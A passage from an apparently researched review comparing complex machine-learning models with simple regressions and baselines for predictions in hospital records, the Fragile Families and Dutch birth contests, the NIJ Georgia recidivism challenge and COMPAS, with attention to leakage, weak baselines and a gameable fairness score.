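Counts beat the transformer on seven of the eight outcomes. They beat the language-model pipeline on five of the eight, though by only 0.0004 for transfer to intensive care. When Gao and colleagues used each patient's latest visit instead, counts did best on four of seven outcomes, the pipeline on two and the transformer on one.

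The counts' lead over the pipeline is uncertain. Averaged over the eight outcomes in the table, the pipeline has a slightly higher AUC than the counts (0.787 compared with 0.781), entirely because of lupus. Only about 100 patients had a new diagnosis of lupus, so chance could have greatly affected that result. On a second measure, which gives more weight to how many of the highest-ranked patients have the disease, the pipeline did worse than the counts for lupus. The safest reading is that the pipeline and the counts tied and that both did better than this transformer.

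The language models were Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which date from 2024 and were small even then, with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which single language models did not reliably beat conventional models on hospital records, but the language models in those studies were also from 2024 and early 2025. The frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how well newer models would perform on patient records. A hospital that wants to use a newer model would have to repeat the comparison.

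The winning models were complex, but they used a simple description of the patient. They included boosting with 776 counts and TabPFN, which gave the best result from counts on five of the eight outcomes. Counting codes discards almost everything about their order and context, but this reduced performance little or not at all. In the four LightGBM models that Gao and colleagues examined, the five most influential features all came from the past year. Grouping the codes into broader categories also improved the count-based models on every outcome. The study did not test whether a points score with ten features would have performed nearly as well.

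K, Flythe and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced artificial intelligence vs simpler models for 1-year death prediction*, tested how much data a transformer needs to predict death within a year among patients on dialysis. Using records of more than 500,000 patients, they trained logistic regression, boosting and transformers on samples of between 500 and 490,197 cases. Even with the largest sample, the transformer did not overtake boosting (0.857 compared with 0.860). Features describing how patients changed over time helped every kind of model. A dialysis provider with a few thousand patients would therefore do better to add such features to its existing model than to train a transformer from scratch.

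### Records where complex models win

Pretrained models have had clear successes with medical records. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares XGBoost, a boosting program, with two foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many patients' histories. The models predicted cancer from the records of participants in All of Us, an American research programme. The table gives AUCs for predictions from data recorded at least three years before diagnosis.

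| Cancer | XGBoost, diagnoses only | XGBoost, more data | CEHR-GPT, same data | MOTOR, with lab tests too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Prostate | 0.884 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Colorectal | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Lung | 0.770 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Ovarian | 0.751 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Pancreatic | 0.655 | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Liver | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
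| Stomach | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns, because both models used diagnoses, drugs, procedures and demographics. CEHR-GPT had a higher AUC than XGBoost for seven of the eight cancers, and its average across all eight was 0.035 higher. The confidence intervals overlap for every cancer, but a better result in seven of eight is unlikely to be due to chance. MOTOR did better still, but it also used laboratory tests and other observations, so its lead does not come from the method alone. Giving XGBoost more kinds of data raised its AUC by an average of 0.056, which is more than the gain from switching to CEHR-GPT.

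Park and colleagues also compared XGBoost with single risk factors that doctors use to decide whom to screen. About 1% of participants carried an inherited mutation linked to pancreatic cancer, and they had the disease at 4.7 times the average rate. The 1% whom XGBoost ranked highest had it at 15.3 times the average rate. For colorectal cancer, however, XGBoost did no better than selecting everyone over the screening age of 45. A points score combining age, family history and mutations would have been a stronger baseline than any one of them alone.

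The results for pancreatic cancer seem to contradict those from EHRSHOT, where counts beat the transformer by a wide margin. Timing is one likely reason. The EHRSHOT task was to predict a diagnosis within the next year, when a record may already list a blocked bile duct or abdominal pain, and counting such codes may be enough. Three years earlier, any signal must lie in fainter patterns across many codes, and pretraining on other patients' histories may help a model find them. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different records and pretrained models.

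Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the drug company Sanofi, report a smaller improvement in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*. They pretrained a transformer on about half of a data set covering 75 million patients, and adapted it to three predictions about whether a patient's asthma would get worse, using about 20,000 to 50,000 patients. They tested it on patients not in the pretraining data. The transformer's AUCs were 0.682, 0.667 and 0.724, compared with 0.647, 0.656 and 0.688 for XGBoost and 0.594, 0.603 and 0.666 for logistic regression.

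All three of those models used laboratory test results. Du and colleagues also tried a transformer using only diagnoses and basic demographics, and it did worse than XGBoost on all three tasks. Pretraining on millions of patients evidently did not make up for the missing drug, procedure and laboratory test codes. A version with all of those codes but not the laboratory test values still had a higher AUC than XGBoost on two of the three tasks. Even the best model's AUCs are modest, which suggests that much of what makes asthma worse is random or absent from the records.

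### Why images, text and signals are different

Few dispute that complex models predict better on images, free text and signals such as heart traces. Hu and colleagues call their superiority clear. The reason is that a single feature of such data, such as one pixel, means little by itself.

In a table, each column has a fixed meaning. More previous arrests point toward reoffending for almost everyone, so a weighted sum can use that number. In an X-ray, the raw features are the brightness values of pixels, and what a value means depends on the pixels around it and on how the patient was standing. A bright spot in the same place may be bone in one patient and a tumour in another. This violates Dawes's condition that a higher value should point the same way whatever the other features are. Words have the same problem, since "bleed" is evidence of a bleed in "brain bleed" but evidence against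 one in "no sign of a bleed".

Image and text tasks also tend to have less irreducible error when the goal is to recognise something already there. If a scan shows a fracture, the image contains the information needed to detect it, so a better model can keep reducing its errors. Whether a prisoner will reoffend within two years depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Developers can also pretrain an image or language model on huge outside datasets, because edges, shapes and grammar are much the same from one dataset to another. There is no comparable supply of outside data for the codes that record school absence or loan repayment.

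People do much of the work in a conventional risk model before fitting it, when they turn raw material into meaningful columns. In Einhorn's study, pathologists did this by rating biopsy slides, and the ratings went into a regression. A neural network that reads slides replaces the pathologists' rating more than it replaces the regression. The claim that complex models excel at images may therefore be true but irrelevant to a buyer considering a product that takes in 20 columns of numbers.

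Whole medical records fall between tables and text. They hold thousands of codes whose meaning can depend on order and context, and there is plenty of data for pretraining. But each code already reflects a clinician's judgement. This may be why pretrained models beat simpler ones on some record-based tasks and only tie or lose on others.

### How published comparisons overstate gains

**Leakage** occurs when the development data include information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. Sometimes a feature is recorded after the outcome, or is partly a record of the outcome itself. A developer may also include the test cases when filling in missing values or selecting features. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They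 also re-examined research on predicting civil war, where several papers had found that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. When they corrected the leakage, that advantage disappeared.

Leakage can raise the measured accuracy of any model, but flexible models are often better at exploiting faint traces of the outcome, so a leaky comparison may favour them. An almost perfect result is one warning sign, and it should not be trusted until leakage has been ruled out. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of complex models that predict violent behaviour and found AUCs as high as 0.99. In six of the studies, the features might have formed part of the outcome's definition.

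**Weak or missing baselines.** *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024) revisited published health studies that had used complex models, and fitted simpler ones with more care. One study had used boosting to predict positive COVID-19 tests from seven yes-or-no features, and reported no baseline. Logistic regression did almost exactly as well. For death after stomach cancer surgery, an automatically built ensemble had an AUC of 0.77 and logistic regression had 0.75.

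Another study used a neural network to predict which COVID-19 patients would die. Fewer than 2% of the patients died, and the study's baseline models did not adjust for how rare deaths were. When Wolfrath and colleagues gave deaths more weight in a logistic regression, it reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.70 for the network. The network's published accuracy was just over 90%, whereas predicting that every patient would survive would have been 98% accurate.

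A baseline can also be weak because it was built for different patients. Magouliotis and colleagues note that EuroSCORE II substantially underestimates deaths from acute aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. A new model can therefore easily outperform it on those patients. The GERAADA score predicts their deaths from nine features, but researchers rarely compare new models with it.

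Unequal inputs are a related problem. One study of heart surgery reported an AUC of 0.87 for a random forest and 0.70 to 0.74 for existing scores, a much larger gain than in the national registries. But the forest also used measurements taken during the operation. A surgeon deciding whether to operate would not have them, so the forest's AUC does not measure how well it would predict risk before surgery.

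**No test elsewhere.** The same group's heart disease example shows how much results can change at another hospital. Researchers had reported 96% accuracy for a transformer developed on 303 patients from Cleveland. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt it and got 90%, compared with 87% for logistic regression. They held out a tenth of the patients for testing, so the difference was about one person. On patients from other sites, logistic regression had higher accuracy than the transformer (74% compared with 70%) and a higher AUC (0.80 compared with 0.77).

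Large data sets do not remove this danger. The organisers of a 2019 contest on predicting sepsis released records of 40,336 patients from two hospitals. The winning team's model had an AUC of 0.868 in cross-validation on those records. At a third hospital, the five highest-scoring teams all scored below zero on the contest's measure of clinical usefulness. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored zero. Wolfrath and colleagues think that simpler models would probably have been more consistent, but they could not check this because the third hospital's records were never released.

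External tests are still uncommon. Only three of the 38 violence studies included one, and only one of the six representative heart surgery studies that Magouliotis and colleagues tabulated did. Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 of the violence studies at high risk of bias. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten outcome events per feature, but the guideline the reviewers followed recommends more than 20 for methods of this kind. Most published results on violence are therefore poor evidence that complex models predict it better than simple ones.

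These problems affect some of the reported gains from complex models less than others. Du and colleagues gave their baselines the same laboratory data and tested on patients who were not in the pretraining data. Park and colleagues compared CEHR-GPT with XGBoost using the same kinds of data. The gains in these two studies are smaller and more believable than those in many of the weaker studies.

### Using AI to find features for a simple model

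If complex models are most useful for turning raw text into meaningful features, a developer could use one only for that step and make the final prediction with a small regression. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents HACHI, a system that does this.

HACHI builds a risk model from doctors' notes using a fixed number of yes-or-no questions, such as five. A language model extracts key phrases from every note, and a penalised regression finds which phrases are associated with the outcome. The language model uses these phrases to propose questions, such as whether the patient has lost consciousness, and answers each one for every patient. The program then tries each question in a small logistic regression and keeps the one that predicts best on separate cases. It revisits each chosen question repeatedly and replaces it whenever it finds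 a better one. After each round, clinicians and data scientists review the questions and change the instructions.

In the first test, Feng and colleagues predicted which children arriving at an emergency department after a head injury had a traumatic brain injury. The first round reached an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of the five questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a scan. The team found that many children had come from another hospital already diagnosed. They removed everyone with earlier scan results, leaving 304 of the 400 injured children, and the AUC fell to 0.90.

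This leak was easy to notice in a list of five questions, but it could have gone unnoticed in a model with thousands of features. Clinicians also objected that a normal score on a standard test of consciousness appeared to raise the risk, so the team required the direction of each feature to agree with the language model's medical knowledge. Dawes and Wainer had likewise wanted people to decide the direction of each feature before combining the features.

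The team then found the model had an AUC of 0.93 at one campus but only 0.71 at the other, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. Giving the campuses equal weight raised the second figure to 0.80 without lowering the first. The final model uses loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal gait. Its overall AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 on the same notes for PECARN, the rule most hospitals use. PECARN's designers wanted it to miss almost no injuries, so AUC is an imperfect test of it, but HACHI's model also raised fewer false alarms when both caught the same share of injuries.

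Feng and colleagues also fitted a better baseline, using features that PECARN's developers had originally considered and others suggested by an AI tool for doctors. It reached 0.88, much closer to the final model. With so few injured children, chance could explain much of the remaining 0.03 gap. The team had also looked at test results between rounds, which may have inflated the final model's score.

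The second test is more persuasive because it includes patients from a later period. The team allowed ten questions for predicting kidney injury after general surgery. In the first round, HACHI considered only the patient's characteristics and had an AUC of 0.60. After the team noted that the type of surgery often matters more and told HACHI to consider surgical risks too, the AUC rose to 0.70. More precise questions and a prompt to consider medicines brought it to 0.73. On patients from April to December 2024, after the development period, the final model had an AUC of 0.76. An established 11-feature score and a regression with 30 features that the AI tool had suggested in one attempt each had an AUC of 0.67.

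Most of the improvement came from asking about the operation, because changing the algorithm would not have supplied that information. Each round took the team one to two hours, and three or four rounds were enough. Clinicians can answer the final questions themselves, so a hospital could use the score without running a language model.

All the patients and teams came from one university's hospitals, and a different team might choose worse questions. The kidney model's later test used old records, so it cannot show how well busy clinicians would answer the questions at the bedside. As of June 2026, tests in real clinical settings were still to come, according to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026).

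## Prediction contests and mass modelling of life outcomes

People who develop a new model usually choose its baseline, its test cases and the results they publish, and any of these choices can make the model look better than it is. A prediction contest removes most of these choices. The organiser gives every team the same data, keeps some outcomes secret, and scores all predictions of those outcomes with a measure announced in advance.

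*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) explains why the results of such a contest are hard to dismiss. Overfitting cannot explain accurate predictions, because the teams never saw the hidden outcomes, and inaccurate predictions cannot be blamed on one team's lack of skill or one unsuitable method. The best of many entries has probably also been lucky, which gives it an advantage over a baseline fixed in advance, so a simple baseline that comes close to winning has done well.

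Contests have weaknesses too. Every team can exploit a leak in the organiser's data. The hidden cases normally come from the same place and period as the training cases, so a contest doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose through population drift. A poor result applies only to the data the teams had, and other facts about the same people might have predicted the outcomes better.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

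The best-known contest of this kind used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also interviewed teachers, tested the children and recorded the condition of the home. By 2017 they had finished the age-15 interviews but had not yet released the data, so Salganik and colleagues could ask other researchers to predict what was in it.

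The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected by the time the child was 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (a self-reported measure of perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the main caregiver had taken job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half the families. They used some of the rest for a public leaderboard and kept the remainder hidden until the end. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

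Salganik and colleagues report a best $R^2$ of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.19 means that the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child. With an $R^2$ of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

The organisers also ran a regression with four features chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, education and marital status. The fourth was the outcome measured at age 9, or a closely related measure. This regression was only slightly less accurate than the best submissions, and it beat many of the others.

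The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and combining submissions barely helped. All the teams tended to fail on the same families. For eviction, layoffs and job training, their errors were large for families that had the event and small for the rest. One would expect this pattern from models with little useful information, since they give every family a probability near the base rate, which is nearly right for most families and badly wrong for the few that had the event.

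The result was uncomfortable because social scientists had published more than 750 articles using these data. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists the explanations that researchers have discussed. Theories of child development may be incomplete or wrong, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. The contest could not distinguish between these explanations. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to look for answers in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. One source of error they identified was important events that happened after the data ended at age 9, which no model could have used.

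### Millions of models for 484 outcomes

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell and colleagues used the same study to predict nearly everything it recorded at age 15 that made sense as a target. Their 484 outcomes range from household income to how often the child eats breakfast on school days. After spending hundreds of hours on software to clean the data, the team had over 15,000 features from birth to age 9 to use as inputs.

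They automated the modelling with up to 340 pipelines per outcome. Each pipeline put the features on a common scale in one of two ways, selected between 1 and 50 of them in one of ten ways, and fitted one of 17 kinds of model, from penalised regressions to neural networks. Trying different settings for each kind of model brought the total to as many as 15,160 models per outcome, and a full run took 959 hours of computing.

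To keep models that scored well by chance from inflating the results, Cantrell and colleagues used nested cross-validation. They divided the families into five parts and set one aside. They repeatedly split the other four into training and selection cases to find the best pipeline, and only then scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been the test set once. As a further check, they used only 2,121 families, half the sample, and are keeping the other half for a single run after peer review.

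The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes it was zero or below, so the chosen model was no better than predicting the average for everyone. The baseline was a regression on the one feature with the strongest linear relationship to the outcome, which a program can find without expert help. Median skill over this baseline was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median $R^2$ was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06.

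The table gives the $R^2$ of both methods for some of the more predictable outcomes.

| Outcome at age 15 | One feature | Winning pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Child's measured height | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Number of other biological children in the household | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 |
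| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child's waist measurement | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The one-feature regression did better than the winning pipeline on 31% of outcomes. That regression was one of the candidates in the search, but selection relied on data from fewer than 1,700 families, and small chance differences between thousands of models often led to a worse choice. This isn't a heavy defeat for complex models, since many of the differences are tiny and the pipeline did better on most outcomes. It does show that when data are scarce, a wide search adds error beyond that from estimating each model's weights.

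Outcomes that concerned only a parent were easier to predict (median $R^2$ of 0.11) than those that concerned only the child (0.02). Scales that combine several questions had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because random variation in the answers partly cancels when they are added together. A school that can choose what to predict would therefore do better to predict a pupil's average grade than the grade in one subject.

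The automated search did about as well as the human contestants. On the five outcomes that both studies covered, the contest's winning scores all fell within the margins of error of the new estimates. The winning scores were slightly higher on four of the five, but the contest winners had more families to train on, and the organisers chose the winners using the same cases that determined their final scores.

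### How a second feature erased the lead on height

Two outcomes stood out, both measures of the child's height at 15, one taken by an interviewer and one reported by the child. For both, the winning pipeline predicted accurately and did much better than the baseline, which had selected the child's sex as its one feature.

Cantrell and colleagues then added a second feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9. The $R^2$ of the simple regression rose from 0.33 to 0.62 for measured height, equal to the winning pipeline's. For self-reported height it rose from 0.31 to 0.58, compared with 0.61 for the winning pipeline.

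A height percentile compares a child with others of the same age and sex, so it carries almost no information about sex. Sex and the percentile therefore each add nearly as much to the prediction as they would alone, but a baseline limited to one feature had to leave one of them out. The pipeline's skill of 0.29 came from common knowledge and was not evidence of complex structure in the data.

A baseline can therefore be so simple that it makes a complex model look better than it is, and the skill figures in this study, though already low, probably overstate what complexity contributed. It is unclear by how much, because Cantrell and colleagues tried a second feature only for height, and they chose it after seeing the result. The complex model also beats the baseline by a large margin on the number of other children in the household, and nobody knows whether a baseline with two well-chosen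 features would close that gap. Having experts design baselines for 484 outcomes was impractical, but an agency that wants to predict one outcome can easily ask its staff which three or four features they would use.

### The contest to predict rearrest in Georgia

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a contest using records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Teams estimated each person's probability of a new arrest in the first, second and third year after release. Each round covered one year and excluded people arrested in earlier years. The records included age, sex, race, prison history and earlier arrests. From the second round, they also included drug tests, jobs and other events during parole.

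The institute scored the forecasts by Brier score. In *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022) compare the winners with a forecast of 50% for everyone, which they call random chance and which scores 0.25, and with eight "naive" models. These models give each person the average rearrest rate in the training data, either overall or among people of the same sex, race or age group, or some combination of these.

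| Group and year | Best demographic model | Best winning entry | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women averaged, year 1 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 10% |
| Men, year 1 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 10% |
| Men, year 2 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 17% |
| Men, year 3 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 9% |
| Women, year 2 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 18% |
| Women, year 3 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 11% |

White and colleagues label the figures in the first row as women's scores, but the figures are consistent with the average of the men's and women's scores. Predicting the women's average from the training data for every woman would have scored about 0.171 in year 1, but their report lists 0.193.

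Chance, here a forecast of 50% for everyone, is a poor baseline because most people were not rearrested in any given year. For women in year 3, the best entry had 54% less error than chance, but the best demographic model, which gave every woman the average rate for women, already had 49% less.

The gains over the demographic models are real, but those models did not use criminal history, so the comparison mixes the value of better features with that of better methods. Porter and Mohler (2022), one of the winning teams, help to separate the two in *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*. They compared methods for predicting rearrest in the first year, and linear regression, logistic regression and boosting all scored 0.192, with a standard error of 0.002. Predicting the base rate for everyone would have scored about 0.209. A plain regression with the right features could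 therefore achieve nearly all of the improvement.

Their final forecast for the first year averaged two boosting models with two regressions. They tried several ways of fitting the weights, but equal weights did best in cross-validation. In the later rounds they relied more on boosting, which may have been better at using the records of events during parole.

The larger gains in year 2 call for some caution because the figures on drug tests, employment and programme attendance were averages over all three years of supervision. A forecast for the second year could therefore draw on events in the third. Porter and Mohler also found that everyone with missing employment figures had avoided rearrest, so they set the risk to zero for the 274 such people in the test data. A parole officer making a forecast at the time would have had neither advantage. The first-year results are more reliable because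 the organisers withheld the supervision records from the test data in that round.

The winning entries mostly scored close together. In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) see no practical difference between the entries. That is too strong for men in year 2, where the best entry had 8.5% less error than the fourth-placed small team, but it fits the other categories better, where the gap ranged from about 1% to 5%. White, Rief and colleagues also report that adding outside data such as census figures helped only slightly. Andrew Wheeler, a member of another winning team, argues in *New paper* (2022) that researchers already working for state agencies could build a good model of this kind with open-source tools.

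### A fairness score that rewarded predicting "no" for everyone

The institute also gave prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and fair to Black and white parolees. It converted each probability to a yes-or-no prediction, counting 50% or more as "yes". It then found the false positive rate for each group, meaning the share of people who were not rearrested but had a prediction of "yes". The score was

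$$(1 - \text{Brier score}) \times \left(1 - \left|\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{white}}\right|\right)$$

Higher is better, and the second factor is 1 when the two rates are equal. A team can easily make them equal by never predicting "yes", since both rates are then zero. In *A note on the multiplicative fairness score* (2021), Mohler and Porter showed that the formula encourages this. A team could lower every probability above 50% to 49.99%. Only about 30% of people were rearrested in the first year and few had an estimate above 50%, so the change had almost no effect on the Brier score.

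| Method | Brier score | Fairness-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.192 | 0.787 |
| Linear regression | 0.192 | 0.793 |
| Regression with a built-in fairness penalty | 0.193 | 0.794 |
| Boosting | 0.192 | 0.796 |
| Boosting, capped below 50% | 0.193 | 0.807 |
| Linear regression, capped below 50% | 0.192 | 0.808 |

The cap did better than a method designed to make predictions fairer. Porter and Mohler used the cap for their forecasts for women, and Wheeler says his team likewise "biased results to say no one was high risk". An even cruder forecast, giving everyone the base rate of 29.8%, would have produced no false positives and scored 0.791. That is higher than the score for logistic regression and almost equal to that for linear regression, even though the forecast doesn't distinguish people by their risk of rearrest.

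The capped forecasts keep some value as a ranking, because people below 50% still have different estimates, but they are useless as yes-or-no predictions. Porter and Mohler say they would have chosen another method if the penalty had counted false negatives, but that change alone would not have closed the loophole. A forecast of "no" for everyone misses every person who is rearrested in each group, so the difference between the groups' false negative rates is again zero. Moving the cutoff wouldn't have closed it either. With a cutoff of 30%, linear regression's score fell to 0.702, while a version capped below the new cutoff got 0.798. The institute could have found the problem before the contest by scoring its own demographic models, because none of them gave anyone a probability as high as 50%.

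### Small surveys against large registers

Cantrell and colleagues caution that their results may not generalize. They had data on about 2,000 families from one survey and predicted six years ahead, whereas social service agencies often have data on far more people and predict only weeks or months ahead. Both differences could make an agency's model more accurate. But agencies usually know less about each person, and their models must work on later cases, while the survey's training and test families all came from the same years. The study also used standard methods available when the project began, and did not include language models or TabPFN, the pretrained network that did well on hospital records.

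A Dutch contest tested two of these limits, sample size and newer methods. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models were trained on a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people. Others were trained on government registers covering about four million people, with records of income, education, housing, family and much else going back to 1995.

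The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) with recall (the share of people who had a child whom the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Both found about two-thirds of the people who had a child. But 91% of the survey model's positive predictions were right, compared with 55% of the register model's.

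Part of this gap arises because 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted both the training and test data to the lower rate, the survey model scored 0.63 (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69), so its lead in F1 could be due to chance. Because the survey could be linked to the registers, both models could also be tested on the same people, which is a better comparison. There the register model's squared error was larger by 0.03, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, so training on four million cases had not made up for the information missing from the registers.

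They mainly left out people's intentions. The survey asked whether people wanted a child and when, and a logistic regression on that answer alone scored 0.64. Only 38% of the survey models did better. When the researchers retrained two of the strongest models without the questions about intentions, performance dropped substantially, and the survey's many other questions could not make up for the loss.

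A second baseline, using age, sex, education, partnership and existing children, scored only 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers, about a third of the winners' scores. This comparison is unfair to the baseline, which predicted a birth only when the probability was at least 50%, while several teams adjusted their cutoffs to get the highest F1. Predicting a birth for everyone would have scored 0.36 on the survey and 0.26 on the registers, so the same regression would have scored much higher with a lower cutoff. The regression on intentions also used the 50% cutoff, which may explain part of the winner's lead over it.

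Two newer methods, a transformer trained on sequences of life events and a fine-tuned language model, each scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the winning boosting model. These entries date from 2024, and the much stronger language models of 2026 might do better. More training data helped up to a point. The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's, but it gained little after about 100,000 people. The survey model's gains became small after about 1,000 people.

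Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error is due to chance. They simulated a population in which everyone who had a partner and wanted a child tried continuously to conceive. Random draws determined when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and who had a child because contraception failed. They then predicted the simulated births from age, partnership and intentions, the only factors besides chance that affected them. F1 still reached only 0.86 to 0.94 for a population like the survey's, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

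The best survey model scores well below that range, so biological chance does not explain all of its errors. The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, though, because real people change their minds, separate or put off trying. Better data could still close some of the gap, since adding the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68.

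The Dutch result suggests that an agency with a large database may improve its predictions more by asking one well-chosen question than by adding millions of records. However, asking works unusually well for births, because having a child is largely a decision and the respondents had no reason to hide their plans. A parolee who knows that the answer affects supervision has good reason to give a reassuring one, and sepsis does not depend on a patient's intentions. In such cases an agency would have to look for other information close to the outcome, such as whether someone has just lost a job or stopped attending treatment.

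## Evaluations of deployed systems in courts, hospitals and schools

Evaluations of deployed systems can test the scores that judges, nurses or school counsellors actually see, whereas contests compare models that nobody has used to make decisions. These evaluations are harder to interpret than contests because people who act on a score may change the outcome it predicted, and because evaluators often don't have the formula.

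### COMPAS against lay people and a two-feature model

COMPAS, a tool that gives American judges scores for defendants' risk of reoffending, had assessed more than a million people by 2018, according to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrests of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used these records in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018).

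*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) summarises the study's design. The researchers picked 1,000 of the defendants and recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person judged 50 defendants, which gave 20 predictions per defendant. Participants read a short paragraph giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, then predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer they learned whether they had been right.

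Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the median participant correctly predicted whether defendants would be arrested again 62.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. The majority vote of each group of 20 participants was right 67% of the time. About 48% of the defendants had a new arrest, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 52% of the time.

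COMPAS and the majority vote disagreed on 308 of the 1,000 defendants. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is right, so the overall accuracies imply that the majority was right about 163 of these people and COMPAS about 145. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the choice of method would still have changed the prediction for about three in ten defendants.

A judge deciding alone is more like one participant than like a group of 20. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, correctly points out that COMPAS beat the individual participants by a statistically significant margin, although the margin was only two or three percentage points.

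In the study's other comparison, which is more relevant to complexity, Dressel and Farid fitted a logistic regression with two features, age and number of prior convictions. It was right about 67% of the time across all 7,214 defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Using all seven features that the participants saw did not improve accuracy. Farič and Bratko (2025), in *Machine bias*, tried a range of methods on the same data and repeatedly got accuracy of 66% to 67%. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, added data on defendants' neighbourhoods in the same county. This barely improved predictions but substantially widened the gaps in risk scores between racial and economic groups.

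Dressel and Farid tested their two-feature model on defendants it had not been fitted to. They averaged its accuracy over 1,000 random splits of the data, each time fitting the model to 80% of the defendants and testing it on the other 20%. COMPAS's vendor, equivant (formerly Northpointe), wrongly objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that they had probably tested the model on the data used to build it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports a further test, in which a regression with age and prior crimes, fitted to the 6,214 defendants outside the original sample, had an AUC of 0.72 on the 1,000 inside it. The vendor cites 0.70 as the accepted standard for a well-designed tool and says that COMPAS meets it. Both tests used people from the same county and years, so they don't show how well the two-feature model would do elsewhere.

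An error in ProPublica's data made COMPAS's 65% accuracy look more impressive than it was. ProPublica included people who did not reoffend only if they had a full two years of follow-up, but included reoffenders without that requirement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the error, which lowers the reoffending rate from about 45% to 36% but barely changes COMPAS's accuracy. At the corrected rate, predicting that no one will reoffend would be right 64% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS. COMPAS does rank defendants better than chance, but its accuracy alone is not evidence of that.

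### Error rates by race

ProPublica's main criticism was that COMPAS made different errors for Black and white defendants. Dressel and Farid found the same pattern in their sample, both in COMPAS's predictions and in the lay people's, although the descriptions given to the lay people did not mention race.

| | COMPAS | Majority of lay people |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, Black defendants | 40.4% | 37.1% |
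| False positives, white defendants | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| False negatives, white defendants | 47.9% | 40.3% |

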